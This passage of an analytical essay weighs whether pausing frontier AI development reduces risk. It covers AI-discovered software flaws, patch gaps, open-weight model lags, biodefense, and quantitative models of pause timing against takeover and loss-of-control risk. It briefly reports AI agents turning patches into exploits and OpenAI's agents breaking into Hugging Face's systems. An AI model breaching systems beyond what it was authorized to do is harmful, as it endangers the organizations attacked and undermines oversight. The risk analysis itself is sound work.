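A patch can also help attackers, which Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula leaves out. A published patch shows where the flaw was, and anyone who hasn't installed it is exposed. Mythos Preview turned public descriptions of flaws and the code changes that fixed them into working exploits with no human help, a job that used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks each. So if AI helps people find and fix flaws faster but not install the patches faster, organizations that are slow to install them can end up worse off.

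Old equipment is the hardest case. Schneier and Lie expect Mythos Preview to be worst at finding flaws in industrial control systems, medical devices and older embedded machines, because it was trained mostly on popular software. An attacker who knows one of those fields well could supply the missing expertise. AI can help a hospital move its records off an obsolete program, but to replace an old scanner, the hospital still has to buy a new one, get it approved and train its staff. The NCSC advises taking offline any system that nobody can patch or monitor.

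### Are attackers ahead yet?

Discoveries of security flaws have clearly surged, a change that Schneier (2026), in *AI Vulnerability Finding*, called "a new world". Hendrix and Faler report that publicly disclosed flaws passed 100,000 for the year on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025.

Attacks have grown more slowly than disclosures. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google's researchers recorded 141 flaws that attackers had used between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. That is a rise from about 11 a month to about 18, while monthly disclosures doubled. Much of the growth seems to come from flaws that were already public, which fits the trouble with patches. In one case, an AI agent found a flaw in remote-access software, and attackers were exploiting it within four days of the announcement.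 These figures are hard to reconcile with the June forecast in Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) that teams patching live systems could expect a steady load for the rest of the year.

The best evidence that AI favors defenders comes from the first half of 2026. Garrity found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3 percent, roughly the rate for flaws in general. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* quotes his conclusion that frontier AI was, for now, more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

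That judgment may already be out of date. Since at least August, criminals have used ARTEX, a free framework that lets an AI model plan and carry out an intrusion. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* describes a 13 November notice in which the FBI said some attackers had gone from choosing a target to holding privileged access in under three hours. They mostly ran ARTEX on cheap Chinese models that are much less capable than frontier models. ARTEX works best on neglected systems such as supplier portals and old services.

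The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. But the attacks exploited old weaknesses, as IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports. The AI tools did nothing that ordinary attackers couldn't already do, but they were faster, cheaper and more persistent. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, this means attackers had increased their investment and many defenders had not matched it.

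On this evidence, AI probably now helps attackers more than defenders at organizations that patch slowly. It is less clear that the risk of a catastrophe has risen much. The known cases involve theft and disruption. The prime minister said the November attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions appeared to be AI-enabled, but even that attack did not interrupt benefit payments.

### Why biology may have no far side

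In software, attackers and defenders search the same code for flaws, and the same model can help either side. Biological attack and defense require different work. An attacker needs to release a contagious pathogen successfully only once, and the disease then spreads without further effort. Defenders must provide vaccines, protective equipment or clean indoor air to a large share of the people the disease could reach, before it arrives or soon afterwards.

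AI could speed up vaccine design, but design can be a small part of the work. Designing Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine in an hour would have saved only a few days. Moderna settled on the design in January 2020, within days of the publication of the virus's genome, and US regulators authorized the vaccine in December. Clinical trials and manufacturing took up most of the months in between, and most of the world waited even longer.

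Respirators and air disinfection are more promising in one respect, because they work without anyone knowing which pathogen is coming. They are the closest thing biology has to a defense against every possible attack. If enough buildings had clean air and enough people had good respirators, a new airborne disease might fail to spread whatever its design. But the equipment has to be built, installed in schools and hospitals, and maintained, and people have to be persuaded to use it. It also wouldn't stop a disease that spreads through food or insects. Better AI might produce cheaper filters or lamps, but it would do much less to relieve the shortage of factories, installers and money.

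### From zero to above zero

A forum essay, *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026), argues that AI must at first increase the risk of extinction from biology, whatever the offense-defense balance. Nobody today can make a pathogen that would kill everyone, the author says, because the necessary science doesn't exist. But AI speeds up science in general, and researchers can't advance biology without learning the parts that a weapon would require. Somebody will therefore eventually gain an ability that nobody has now, even if every AI model refuses to help.

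One commenter disputes the argument's starting point and guesses that some states could already make such a weapon but have refrained because no state wants the result. If so, AI mainly changes how many other people could make one. The argument also applies only to extinction, not to a pathogen that kills millions, because the risk of that is already above zero.

Its weakest step is dismissing the offense-defense balance. Whether a pathogen could kill everyone depends partly on the defenses it meets. A pathogen that would be unstoppable in 2026 might fail if most buildings had clean air and every home had a respirator. Scientific knowledge can rise above zero regardless of the balance, but it can create the ability to cause extinction only if defenses stay as poor as they are now.

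The essay's argument is stronger when it compares 2036 with AI to 2036 without it. If AI fits a century of progress into a decade, the dangerous knowledge arrives decades sooner. But faster progress can lower the total risk over the whole dangerous period. Suppose, for illustration, that at the ordinary pace it takes a century to get from the first such pathogen to defenses that would stop it, and that the hazard rate in between is 0.1 percent a year. The risk over that century adds up to nearly 10 percent. If AI shortens the gap to a decade, the risk at the same hazard rate adds up to about 1 percent. The hazard rate would have to rise about tenfold to cancel that gain.

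The author thinks faster science would be more dangerous per year because governments would have much less time to notice and respond to each threat. The author leaves open whether it would be more dangerous per unit of research. The gain also shrinks if defenses such as clean indoor air don't speed up along with the science.

Several commenters object that AI could speed up protection too, for example by watching for early signs of an outbreak. One cites Mythos Preview as proof that defenders with a small head start can simply patch everything the model finds. The patching figures show that this was far from simple, even in cybersecurity, where copying a fix takes almost no effort.

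The essay does describe a way for the dangerous period to end, but an unattractive one. It argues that AI could remove the danger only by controlling all biological research, which in practice means controlling nearly everything. Keeping the period short would then require AI to gain that much power quickly, leaving little time to make sure it could be trusted.

### What novices managed in the laboratory

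That argument concerns what the best scientists could do with better science, but AI might also let untrained people do what experts can do now. Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial published in February 2026. They had 153 novices attempt laboratory work, some with AI models and some with only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2 percent completed the set of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without.

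If the two groups were about the same size, four people succeeded in one and five in the other. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. By a rough calculation, it would have missed a true doubling of the completion rate more than half the time. The participants also used models from mid-2025, so the result is reassuring about those models but is only weak evidence about later ones.

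It still contrasts sharply with the experience of the Anthropic engineers who woke up to a finished exploit. A model can do the whole job itself in software, where it is clear at once whether an attempt has worked, but a person has to do laboratory work by hand, and a mistake may take days to show. Novices may therefore gain from AI later in biology than in hacking, even if the models have equal knowledge of both.

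### Comparing the two domains

AI probably already helps cyberattackers more than defenders, at least where systems are poorly maintained, but nobody can confidently say the same of bioweapons. Cyberattacks are frequent and mostly survivable, so analysts can count them each month and see a change within a year. Biological attacks are too rare to show a trend, so the first clear sign that AI had given attackers an advantage might be a disaster.

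The ways to close the cyber window are fairly well understood. Organizations would have to install fixes much faster, retire machines that nobody can fix, and stop shipping new code with old kinds of flaws. In biology, the window would close if a country built protection that works against unfamiliar diseases and reaches most of the population, but this may never happen. The alternative in the forum essay, an AI that controls all research, would also close the window but would raise a larger question.

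Defenders of existing software now seem to lack time more than capability. Models already find far more flaws than people can fix, so a model that finds even more would mostly add to the backlog. More capable models could help test patches and rewrite old programs, but they would also give attackers stronger tools. Defense against bioweapons depends even more on time, and on money.

A halt to frontier development at the end of 2026 would therefore come at a different point in each domain. In cybersecurity it would begin inside the window, and its value would depend on how quickly people installed fixes that were already available. In biology it might still be early, with years of construction needed before it could safely end.

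## What does a pause stop, and what continues?

A pause stops only the growth in capability of the best AI systems. Meanwhile, older capabilities keep spreading, people find better ways to use the models they have, and defenders keep patching software and building stockpiles. A pause during the offense-favored window reduces the danger only if these changes help defenders more than they help attackers.

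### How far behind the frontier attackers are

Attackers who can't get a frontier model can usually download a slightly older model. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organization, found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general capability index. The previous October it had estimated a gap of about three months (*Open-weight models*), so the gap has stayed small.

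The lag in hacking ability seems somewhat longer. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on short tasks and one nearly seven months older on simulated networks. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that figure for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. The two sources use different tests, so it is unclear whether the lag has grown since July.

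The true lag may be longer. According to *How far behind are open models*, the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. The gap may also be wider on harder tasks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* describes two simulated break-ins run by the testing company Vals. A downloadable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek met 73 percent of the objectives, compared with 81 percent for a restricted OpenAI model. In the harder break-in, the DeepSeek model met 21 of 31 objectives and the OpenAI model met 27.

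AISI warns against extending its cyber results to other fields. For biology, Adler (2025), in *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?*, also expects a lag of months, because developers improve models mainly by adding data and chips and have few secret techniques left. Adler, who used to lead dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, notes that DeepSeek roughly matched OpenAI's o1 four months after o1's preview, but the match was in general reasoning, which is weaker evidence about pathogens.

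A pause can't undo a release, because once a model's weights are public, nobody can withdraw them or stop users from removing the safeguards. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier models within a year. If that trend continued through a one-year pause, by the end people could be running models at home that were about as good as those at the frontier.

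### Doing more with the same model

Attackers can also improve without a new model. Help Net Security reports that, according to AISI's testers, better scaffolding, a bigger budget or human guidance could each have improved the results on their hardest range. During a pause, anyone can keep improving scaffolding, which is the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and check its own work.

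Low prices also help attackers. In the Vals tests, one attempt cost $2 to $3 with the DeepSeek model and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make at least five times as many attempts with the weaker DeepSeek model, which makes up for some of its failures.

Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim. More patching during a pause would therefore give attackers more of these openings, unless software makers also shortened the wait between publishing a fix and delivering it. Shortening that wait mostly means changing procedures, so it doesn't require better AI.

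### Why training gets cheaper

Other developers can also train their own models, and the cost of doing so keeps falling. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown analyzed this in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They write a model's performance as:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money spent on training, f_h gives the computation that money buys, and f_a gives the performance a developer can get from that computation. Both functions rise over time because chips and algorithms improve. A given level of performance therefore costs less each year, so more people can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys more performance each year (the performance effect).

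Pilz, Heim and Brown cite figures that are now dated but give a sense of scale. The computation needed for a fixed level of image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, while the computation that a dollar buys doubled about every two years. If both trends held during a two-year pause, better algorithms would cut the cost of training a given model by a factor of about 6.3, and cheaper chips would halve it again. A training run that cost $100 million, as GPT-4's reportedly did, would then cost about $8 million. If the pause also stopped research on algorithms, the cost would fall only to $50 million, so how far costs fall depends heavily on whether the pause covers research or only large training runs.

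Normally, the access effect gives small developers last year's capabilities while the performance effect gives large ones new capabilities, so the leaders stay ahead. Pilz, Heim and Brown describe an exception for tasks with a performance ceiling. Software for reading handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, which left the leaders almost nothing to gain and let others catch up. A frontier pause creates a similar ceiling by agreement. It limits the performance effect for the developers who take part but does little to limit the access effect.

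The leaders would keep one advantage in having far more chips, which let them run many more copies of an equally good model. A leading company could use those copies to check code for the public's benefit even after others had matched its model.

### A jump when the pause ends

The performance effect builds up unused during a pause. In the two-year example, a developer that still had $100 million to spend when the pause ended could train with about 13 times as much effective computation as before, counting both cheaper chips and better algorithms. The increase would be larger if the developer had also kept buying chips to serve its customers.

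Even if the resulting jump took AI no further than it would have gone without a pause, it would compress two years of progress into one training run. Developers would skip the intermediate models that testers might have used to see which abilities were coming, and defenders might lose the time to respond to each. If the pause had begun inside the window, the jump might carry the world past the most dangerous part, or into a more dangerous part that nobody had prepared for.

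The size of the jump depends on how the pause works. Developers that expected a long pause would have less reason to buy chips for training, though they would still need chips to run existing models. An agreement could also end in stages, with a cap on the computation in each new training run and time for testing between runs.

### Defenses that need time and defenses that need better AI

People could finish some defenses even if nobody ever trained a better model. For example, governments could stockpile respirators, and companies that sell synthetic DNA could start checking orders for dangerous sequences. These time-dependent defenses need money, workers and political decisions, and a pause gives people longer to supply them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of work adaptation, meaning anything that reduces the harm from a capability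 once it has spread to a given extent.

Other defenses are capability-dependent, meaning they need AI that doesn't exist yet. Examples might include a system that finds a treatment for an unfamiliar engineered toxin, or one that writes complex software with no exploitable flaws. A pause blocks these defenses for as long as it lasts.

Many defenses need both. After getting access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Yet Mozilla said it hadn't seen a bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, as The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* reports. Better AI replaced a great many hours of expert work, and Mozilla could in principle have got the same result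 with more time and a much larger security team.

The start date of a pause determines what defenders lose. If a pause had begun in March 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Mozilla might not have had the model. Mozilla would have kept the model and gained time to use it if the pause had begun in May.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* calls a system for discovering bugs "necessary but not sufficient", since its engineers also had to weed out duplicates and track each bug. Human labor has become scarce elsewhere too. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes "Black October", a wave of critical disclosures that strained the people who respond to security incidents. He takes the strain as a sign that the system is working and expects the rise in disclosures to take a long time to level off. A pause would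 give these workers time to clear the backlog before a stronger model added to it.

But a backlog of known flaws doesn't include everything a stronger model would find. In November OpenAI said its GPT-6 Cyber model had found at least 81 new flaws in Firefox, months after Mozilla's big cleanup. The same model helped prepare patches for 948 potential flaws in Linux at a cost of $1.2 million, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Perhaps more searching with Mythos Preview would have found the same 81 flaws. If not, a pause before GPT-6 Cyber would have left them for someone else to find later.

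An exemption for defensive training would be hard to design, because training that makes a model better at patching flaws could also make it better at exploiting them. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's skill at both to the same general improvements.

### The defensive head start

The months before a capability spreads from the frontier to most attackers can give defenders a head start. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls such periods "adaptation buffers". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that using them well is more realistic, and less authoritarian, than trying to keep the technology from spreading.

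Developers can use the buffer by restricting who gets access to a model. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview so that defenders could start securing important systems before similar models became widely available. OpenAI has also limited its strongest cyber capabilities to defenders it trusts.

There is some evidence that early access helps defenders. Mediafax quotes a summary of a paper on 13 large US companies with early access to Mythos Preview. The companies disclosed about 120 percent more flaws than expected from a comparison with 267 Chinese technology companies. Compared with 26 large companies outside China, the gain was about 40 percent. Even the lower figure could overstate the benefit, because Anthropic chose the participants and disclosed flaws aren't always fixed.

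Also, only the defenders whom developers select get the head start. Some security researchers complain that the limits on OpenAI's program leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA. A small hospital may not get access until attackers do. Open-weight models can help defenders without access. The Next Web reports that the AI company Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026 (*Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*).

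That break-in prompted Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, to warn in his August 2026 essay *The Defender's Window* that defenders have an advantage now but must act within months. His "window" is this head start, not the offense-favored window. He notes that open-weight models are only a few months behind in cyber capabilities and predicts that another open-weight model, due at the end of August, will make the threat grow much faster. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* identifies that model as GLM-5.3, which later produced the Firefox attacks.

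Brockman recommends both kinds of defense. The time-dependent kind includes isolating networks, removing permissions that people no longer need, and working through lists of known flaws. Existing models can help with this work. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, found 13 problems with Brockman's personal website in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour. This anecdote suggests that many organizations have yet to use what is already available, though the site was very simple and Brockman's company sells the model.

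For the longer term, Brockman puts his hopes in more capable AI. OpenAI has begun training models to write "superhumanly secure code", and he expects AI to make formal verification (proving mathematically that a program behaves as its designers specified) practical. Both could reduce the number of new flaws. A pause on training would stop OpenAI's work on secure code, but formal verification could continue to the extent that existing models are good enough at proofs.

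### When only the leaders pause

Even a short head start from restricted release can help defenders, since Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in a single month. Uren (2026), in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, therefore goes too far in suggesting that restricted release has lost its point because open-weight models are catching up so fast. But the head start lasts only while the leading developers stay ahead, and a pause that binds only them lets everyone else catch up.

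Suppose a frontier developer finishes the first model with some dangerous skill today and gives it to defenders at once. Defenders need nine months to prepare, but attackers get an equivalent model after six, so defenders are exposed for three months. If nobody pauses, the frontier reaches a new dangerous level every six months, and each level leaves defenders exposed for another three months. The table shows the number of exposed months over the first two years.

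| After the first dangerous model | Months of exposure in two years |
|---|---|
| Nobody pauses | 9 |
| The leaders pause, and followers stop once they catch up | 3 |
| Everyone pauses at once | 0 |
| The leaders pause, and followers release new levels openly at months 12 and 18 | 15 |

Attackers get the existing capability on the same date whether or not the leaders pause, so the first three months of exposure still happen. The pause prevents further levels of capability only if the followers stop too. If they carry on, they become the new frontier, and defenders get each new model at the same time as attackers, which leaves them exposed to it for nine months instead of three.

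The figures are invented, and they depend heavily on two assumptions. If better models let defenders prepare in six months instead of nine, there would be no exposure without a pause, and the leaders' pause would only take away the better models. Followers may also slow down once they no longer have a leader to copy. If they took until month 24 to reach the next level, the figure in the last row would fall from 15 months to 3.

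A pause could also encourage followers to do more research. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, antra, a contributor to the research group Anima Labs, says that research outside the big companies is feasible but not worth doing while everyone expects the frontier developers to get there first. A pause would remove that discouragement. Antra also claims that a ban on training new AI systems could last at most three or four years before someone defected. This is an informal conversation and antra gives no data for that estimate, but the point about incentives is plausible.

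Pilz, Heim and Brown likewise think a coordinated pause would probably work only while few developers have the dangerous capability. A longer pause might require global agreement and strict oversight of chips, and even those measures might not be enough.

Followers sometimes delay their releases. Z.ai waited two weeks before releasing GLM-5.3's weights while selected security companies tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Tuskira estimates that it takes three to five months to get from the report of a flaw to an installed fix, so two weeks gives defenders far too little time to act on what the testers found.

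### When a pause inside the window would reduce risk

Whether a pause gives defenders enough time depends mostly on the developers behind the leaders. They have to stop too, or be slow enough that defenders finish preparing before those developers surpass the models the leaders had when the pause began. A pause by a few US companies at the end of 2026 would not clearly meet this condition, since Chinese developers were only months behind and were releasing their models' weights.

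A pause also helps only if most of the unfinished defenses need time rather than better AI, and if someone is paying for them. In cybersecurity, a large backlog of known flaws makes a short pause more useful than it would have been a year earlier. The benefit would shrink as people cleared the backlog, until the remaining problems were mostly flaws that only better models could find and machines that nobody could update. In biology, the same reasoning could justify a much longer pause, but only if governments were installing air filters and buying respirators.

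Defenders must also improve faster than attackers learn to use existing models, because limits on training don't prevent that learning. The pause must end gradually so that stored-up progress doesn't arrive all at once. If followers keep advancing or defenders don't use the time, a pause inside the window gives attackers longer to exploit the same weaknesses.

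## How can the options be compared in numbers?

A pause can lower the transition risk of superintelligence while raising the total risk from attackers. An analyst can weigh these risks together by estimating the chance of avoiding a catastrophe under each option. Nobody knows the inputs, so the estimates can't determine when to pause, but they do show which inputs would change the answer.

### When waiting pays

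Damon Binder published a very simple model of this trade-off in 2021. Humanity chooses when to launch a superintelligent system. Until then it faces a background hazard rate r. At the launch, the transition either goes well, with probability p, or ends in catastrophe. If the launch happens at time t, the chance of success is:

P(t) = p(t) × exp(−∫r)

The integral ∫r is the exposure up to time t, meaning the hazard rate added up over time, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call cumulative risk. Ten years at 1 percent a year is 10 points of exposure, or 0.1, so the chance of survival is e^(−0.1), or 90.5 percent.

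Waiting gives researchers time to raise p, but it also adds exposure. Writing p′ for the yearly gain in p, waiting pays as long as:

p′/p > r

The best time to launch is when the two sides are equal. This happens when safety's proportional rate of improvement has fallen to the background hazard, as Bostrom (2026) summarizes Binder's result in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. For example, if p is 90 percent and rises by one point a year, its proportional gain is about 1.1 percent a year. Waiting is better if the background hazard is below 1.1 percent a year.

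If the background hazard r is constant and transition risk shrinks at a steady rate k, the rule simplifies to waiting until transition risk has fallen to r/(r + k). When transition risk shrinks at 10 percent a year, the acceptable level is about 1 percent if the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, and about 17 percent if it is 2 percent a year.

If a system has a 10 percent transition risk today, humanity should wait 23 years before launching it in the quieter world, but launch it immediately in the more dangerous one.

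The rule also suggests that a government might launch too early if it fears destruction in a war, because it then faces a higher hazard than humanity as a whole does. If it puts that hazard at 1 percent a year, it would accept a transition risk of about 9 percent, even though humanity would do better to wait until that risk fell to 1 percent.

### A worked example

Inside the offense-favored window, r depends on AI capability, and a pause holds it steady unless defenses improve.

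The numbers in this example are invented. At the normal pace of development, the window lasts three years. The hazard rises in a straight line from zero to 2 percent a year at the midpoint, then falls back to zero. Plotted over time, the hazard forms a triangle whose area is half of three years times 2 percent a year, or 3 points of exposure.

Transition risk starts at 10 percent and shrinks only during a pause, at 10 percent a year. The example counts the background hazard only during a pause outside the window, at 0.1 percent a year. Rates compound continuously, so a five-year pause cuts transition risk to 6.1 percent.

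| Option | Transition risk | Exposure in points | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 10% | 3.0 | 87.3% |
| Double speed through the window | 10% | 1.5 | 88.7% |
| Five-year pause before the window | 6.1% | 3.5 | 90.7% |
| Five-year pause at the peak | 6.1% | 13.0 | 82.5% |
| The same, with defenses cutting the hazard at 50% a year | 6.1% | 6.7 | 87.9% |
| Five-year pause after the window | 6.1% | 3.5 | 90.7% |
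| The same, with transition risk shrinking at 20% a year | 3.7% | 3.5 | 93.0% |

Without a pause, for instance, the calculation is 0.9 × exp(−0.03), or 87.3 percent.

Double speed gains little here because the window is less dangerous than the transition. Even an instant crossing would raise the chance of success only to 90 percent, which is less than a five-year pause before or after the window would give. If the peak hazard were above about 5 percent a year instead of 2, double speed would give a better chance than either pause. Combining the two approaches, with a five-year pause followed by a double-speed crossing, gives 92.1 percent.

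In the example, double speed is worse than the normal pace if it raises transition risk from 10 percent to more than about 11.3 percent. Suppose safety researchers could also cut transition risk at 10 percent a year during ordinary development. Double speed would give them 18 fewer months to work, leaving transition risk at 11.6 percent instead of 10, which would make it slightly worse than the normal pace. It would be better again if more capable models helped researchers make up the lost time.

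A longer pause brings diminishing returns. A five-year pause before the window adds 3.4 percentage points to the chance of success. Extending it to 23 years, the best length by Binder's rule, adds another 3.2 points.

### Why pauses before and after the window tie

The two pauses give the same result because the example assumes they have the same effects. Each adds half a point of exposure, both cut transition risk equally, and the window adds 3 points either way. A reason to prefer one pause has to come from something that differs between the two dates.

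Safety work could move at a different speed after the window. If transition risk then shrank at 20 percent a year, the late pause would give 93.0 percent. Bostrom expects safety work to go faster once researchers can study the system they plan to launch. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from a group that forecasts AI progress, also puts more value on slowing down late, when smarter AI systems can help with safety research.

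Defensive work could favor the early pause instead. The example leaves out any benefit from defenses built before the window opens. If five years of preparation lowered the whole hump at 10 percent a year, the early pause would give 91.8 percent. At 50 percent a year, it would give 93.2 percent, slightly better than the late pause with faster safety work.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist who studies how long safety knowledge stays useful, models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. The catastrophe in the model is loss of control over AI rather than an attack by people, and the danger rises throughout the period, with no later stage at which it falls. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan takes both figures from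 an example by the AI Futures Project.

In this model, a short pause reduces cumulative hazard, per month, by:

v = mA − w

Here m is the rate at which a month of safety research lowers all later hazard, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard during a pause. At the start, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.00235, so a month of pausing lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.117. From month 15.9 onward, pausing raises the cumulative hazard, because the current model is by then very dangerous and safety research has little remaining hazard to reduce.

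Gan also compares start dates for a year-long pause in which developers move their research computing into safety work. Starting immediately cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent, and no later start does better. Making safety research three times as productive by the end of the period doesn't change that. A later start is noticeably better only if half of the early safety knowledge also becomes useless. The best time to start is then month 9.2, which leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause.

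So faster safety work later on is enough by itself to justify waiting in the worked example but not in Gan's model, mostly because the two place the danger at different times. The example puts the whole transition after the window, so a late pause can still make it safer. In Gan's model, each advance carries part of the risk, and a late pause can't protect developers from advances they have already made.

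The tie also depends on the hazard being low after the dangerous period. If it settled at 0.5 percent a year instead of 0.1, the late pause would give 88.9 percent, only slightly more than the double-speed option. If it settled above about 0.86 percent a year, a five-year pause would be worse than no pause.

### Pausing at the peak

The 0.86 percent limit also applies inside the window if defenses don't improve. In the example, the hazard rises above that level just under eight months after the window opens and falls below it just under eight months before the window closes. A five-year pause that begins during the roughly 20 months in between lowers the chance of success. A government that meant to pause just before the window could therefore start half a year late and still raise the chance of success, but starting a full year late would lower it.

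Even a short pause at the peak does harm. The transition risk of 10 percent is already below the 17 percent acceptable under Binder's rule when the hazard is 2 percent a year, so each extra month of pause adds more risk from attackers than it removes from the transition. A five-year pause adds 10 percentage points of exposure, more than three times the exposure from the whole window at the normal pace.

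Better defenses can reverse this result. If they cut the hazard at a rate of 50 percent a year, which removes 39 percent of it in the first year, the pause adds 3.7 points of exposure instead of 10. The chance of success with a pause then rises from 82.5 to 87.9 percent, slightly better than without one. The pause breaks even when defenses cut the hazard at about 40 percent a year.

This calculation doesn't include the possibility that the same defenses would also make the second half of the crossing safer. If they worked just as well against more capable attackers, the chance of success would be 89.1 percent and the break-even rate would fall to about 28 percent a year. Clean indoor air would probably keep working, but software patches would protect less well against a stronger model.

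A short pause might end before better defenses make much difference. If defenses improve by 50 percent a year, a one-year pause at the peak gives an 86.9 percent chance of a safe crossing, or 87.4 percent if the rest of the crossing also gets safer. The chance without a pause is about the same, at 87.3 percent. Most of the benefit of pausing comes after the first year, once the hazard has fallen.

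### How much depends on transition risk

The example's 10 percent transition risk is near the middle of a very wide range of opinion. In its proposals, the AI Futures Project uses a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover if development proceeds at full speed, and supposes that strict risk limits could reduce it to around 40 percent, but both figures are purely examples. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent, and the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the chance of takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent. These estimates cover different events and periods, so they are only a rough guide to what the example should assume.

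The next table changes the initial transition risk and leaves everything else as it was. Defenses don't improve during the pause at the peak.

| Initial transition risk | No pause | Double speed | Pause before the window | Pause at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96.1% | 97.5% | 96.0% | 87.3% |
| 10% | 87.3% | 88.7% | 90.7% | 82.5% |
| 25% | 72.8% | 73.9% | 81.9% | 74.5% |
| 75% | 24.3% | 24.6% | 52.6% | 47.9% |

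A five-year pause at the peak breaks even at a transition risk of about 21 percent. Someone who estimates the risk at 1 percent has no reason to pause and should want to get through the window quickly. At an estimate of 75 percent, a pause at almost any point is worth accepting, because even the worst-timed one nearly doubles the chance of success.

Two people can therefore agree completely about the window and still disagree about whether to pause during it. The timing of a pause matters most to people whose estimates fall in the middle, who see the two dangers as similar in size.

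The figures for high transition risk also assume that safety work reduces the risk by the same percentage each year, however dangerous the system is. If transition risk were 75 percent because nobody knew how to make superintelligence safe, it might not shrink by 10 percent a year. If safety work made no progress, any pause would add exposure without reducing transition risk.

### What the model leaves out

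The example has only one developer, so nobody can overtake it during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a rival country six months behind the leader. The rival initially gets about 81 percent of its progress from what the leader has already discovered. This help fades as the gap closes, so the rival needs about 12 months, not six, to catch a leader that has paused.

A leader acting alone might then get one year of pause instead of five. In the worked example, a one-year pause before the window gives 88.2 percent, which is lower than the figure for double speed. If the rival then took the lead and still faced a 10 percent transition risk, the pause would have gained nothing.

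In Gan's model, some rules that make the leader's own development safer raise the total risk worldwide, because they slow the leader late in the race, when the rival can catch up at a dangerously high level of capability.

An agreement between the two countries could allow a longer pause, but Gan finds that the agreement becomes harder to maintain over time. Both sides keep adding computing power while they wait, so either could reach the old frontier faster if it secretly resumed work. The other side would have less time to respond, and deterring a breach would require more monitoring. With the paper's illustrative numbers, the agreement can last nearly 19 months, or nearly 32 if monitoring costs half as much, both well short of the five years in the worked example.

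A pause may also fail to stop attackers' capabilities from growing. Suppose a five-year pause begins just as the window opens, but these capabilities keep growing at a quarter of the normal pace. By the end, the world is 15 months into the window and close to the peak. Exposure is 6.1 points instead of 3.5, and the chance of success is 88.4 percent instead of 90.7. The pause is still better than developing AI at the normal pace, but no longer better than doubling that pace.

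The example also leaves out the jump in progress that can follow a pause, which could shorten the crossing and reduce the exposure. Gan finds that this effect alone could lower the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points for a year-long pause at the start of the 18-month period, even if safety researchers learned nothing. But that result assumes that making the same progress faster is no more dangerous. If faster progress is harder to control, the jump after a pause could cancel the gain or do net harm.

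Finally, the model counts only complete success or catastrophe. An attack that shut down hospitals for a month or killed a hundred thousand people would not lower the chance of success in the model, and neither would deaths caused by a delay in medical progress. Partial disasters also affect later risk. A serious attack might lead governments to fund defenses they had put off, or it might start a war that would end any agreement to pause.

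## Should development halt before the window opens?

In the worked example, a five-year pause before the offense-favored window did exactly as well as one after it. People who favor an early halt therefore need reasons that the example leaves out. They argue that the most dangerous capabilities do not exist yet and could not be withdrawn once they spread. If so, halting before anyone develops them would avoid the window altogether.

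### Discoveries that nobody can undo

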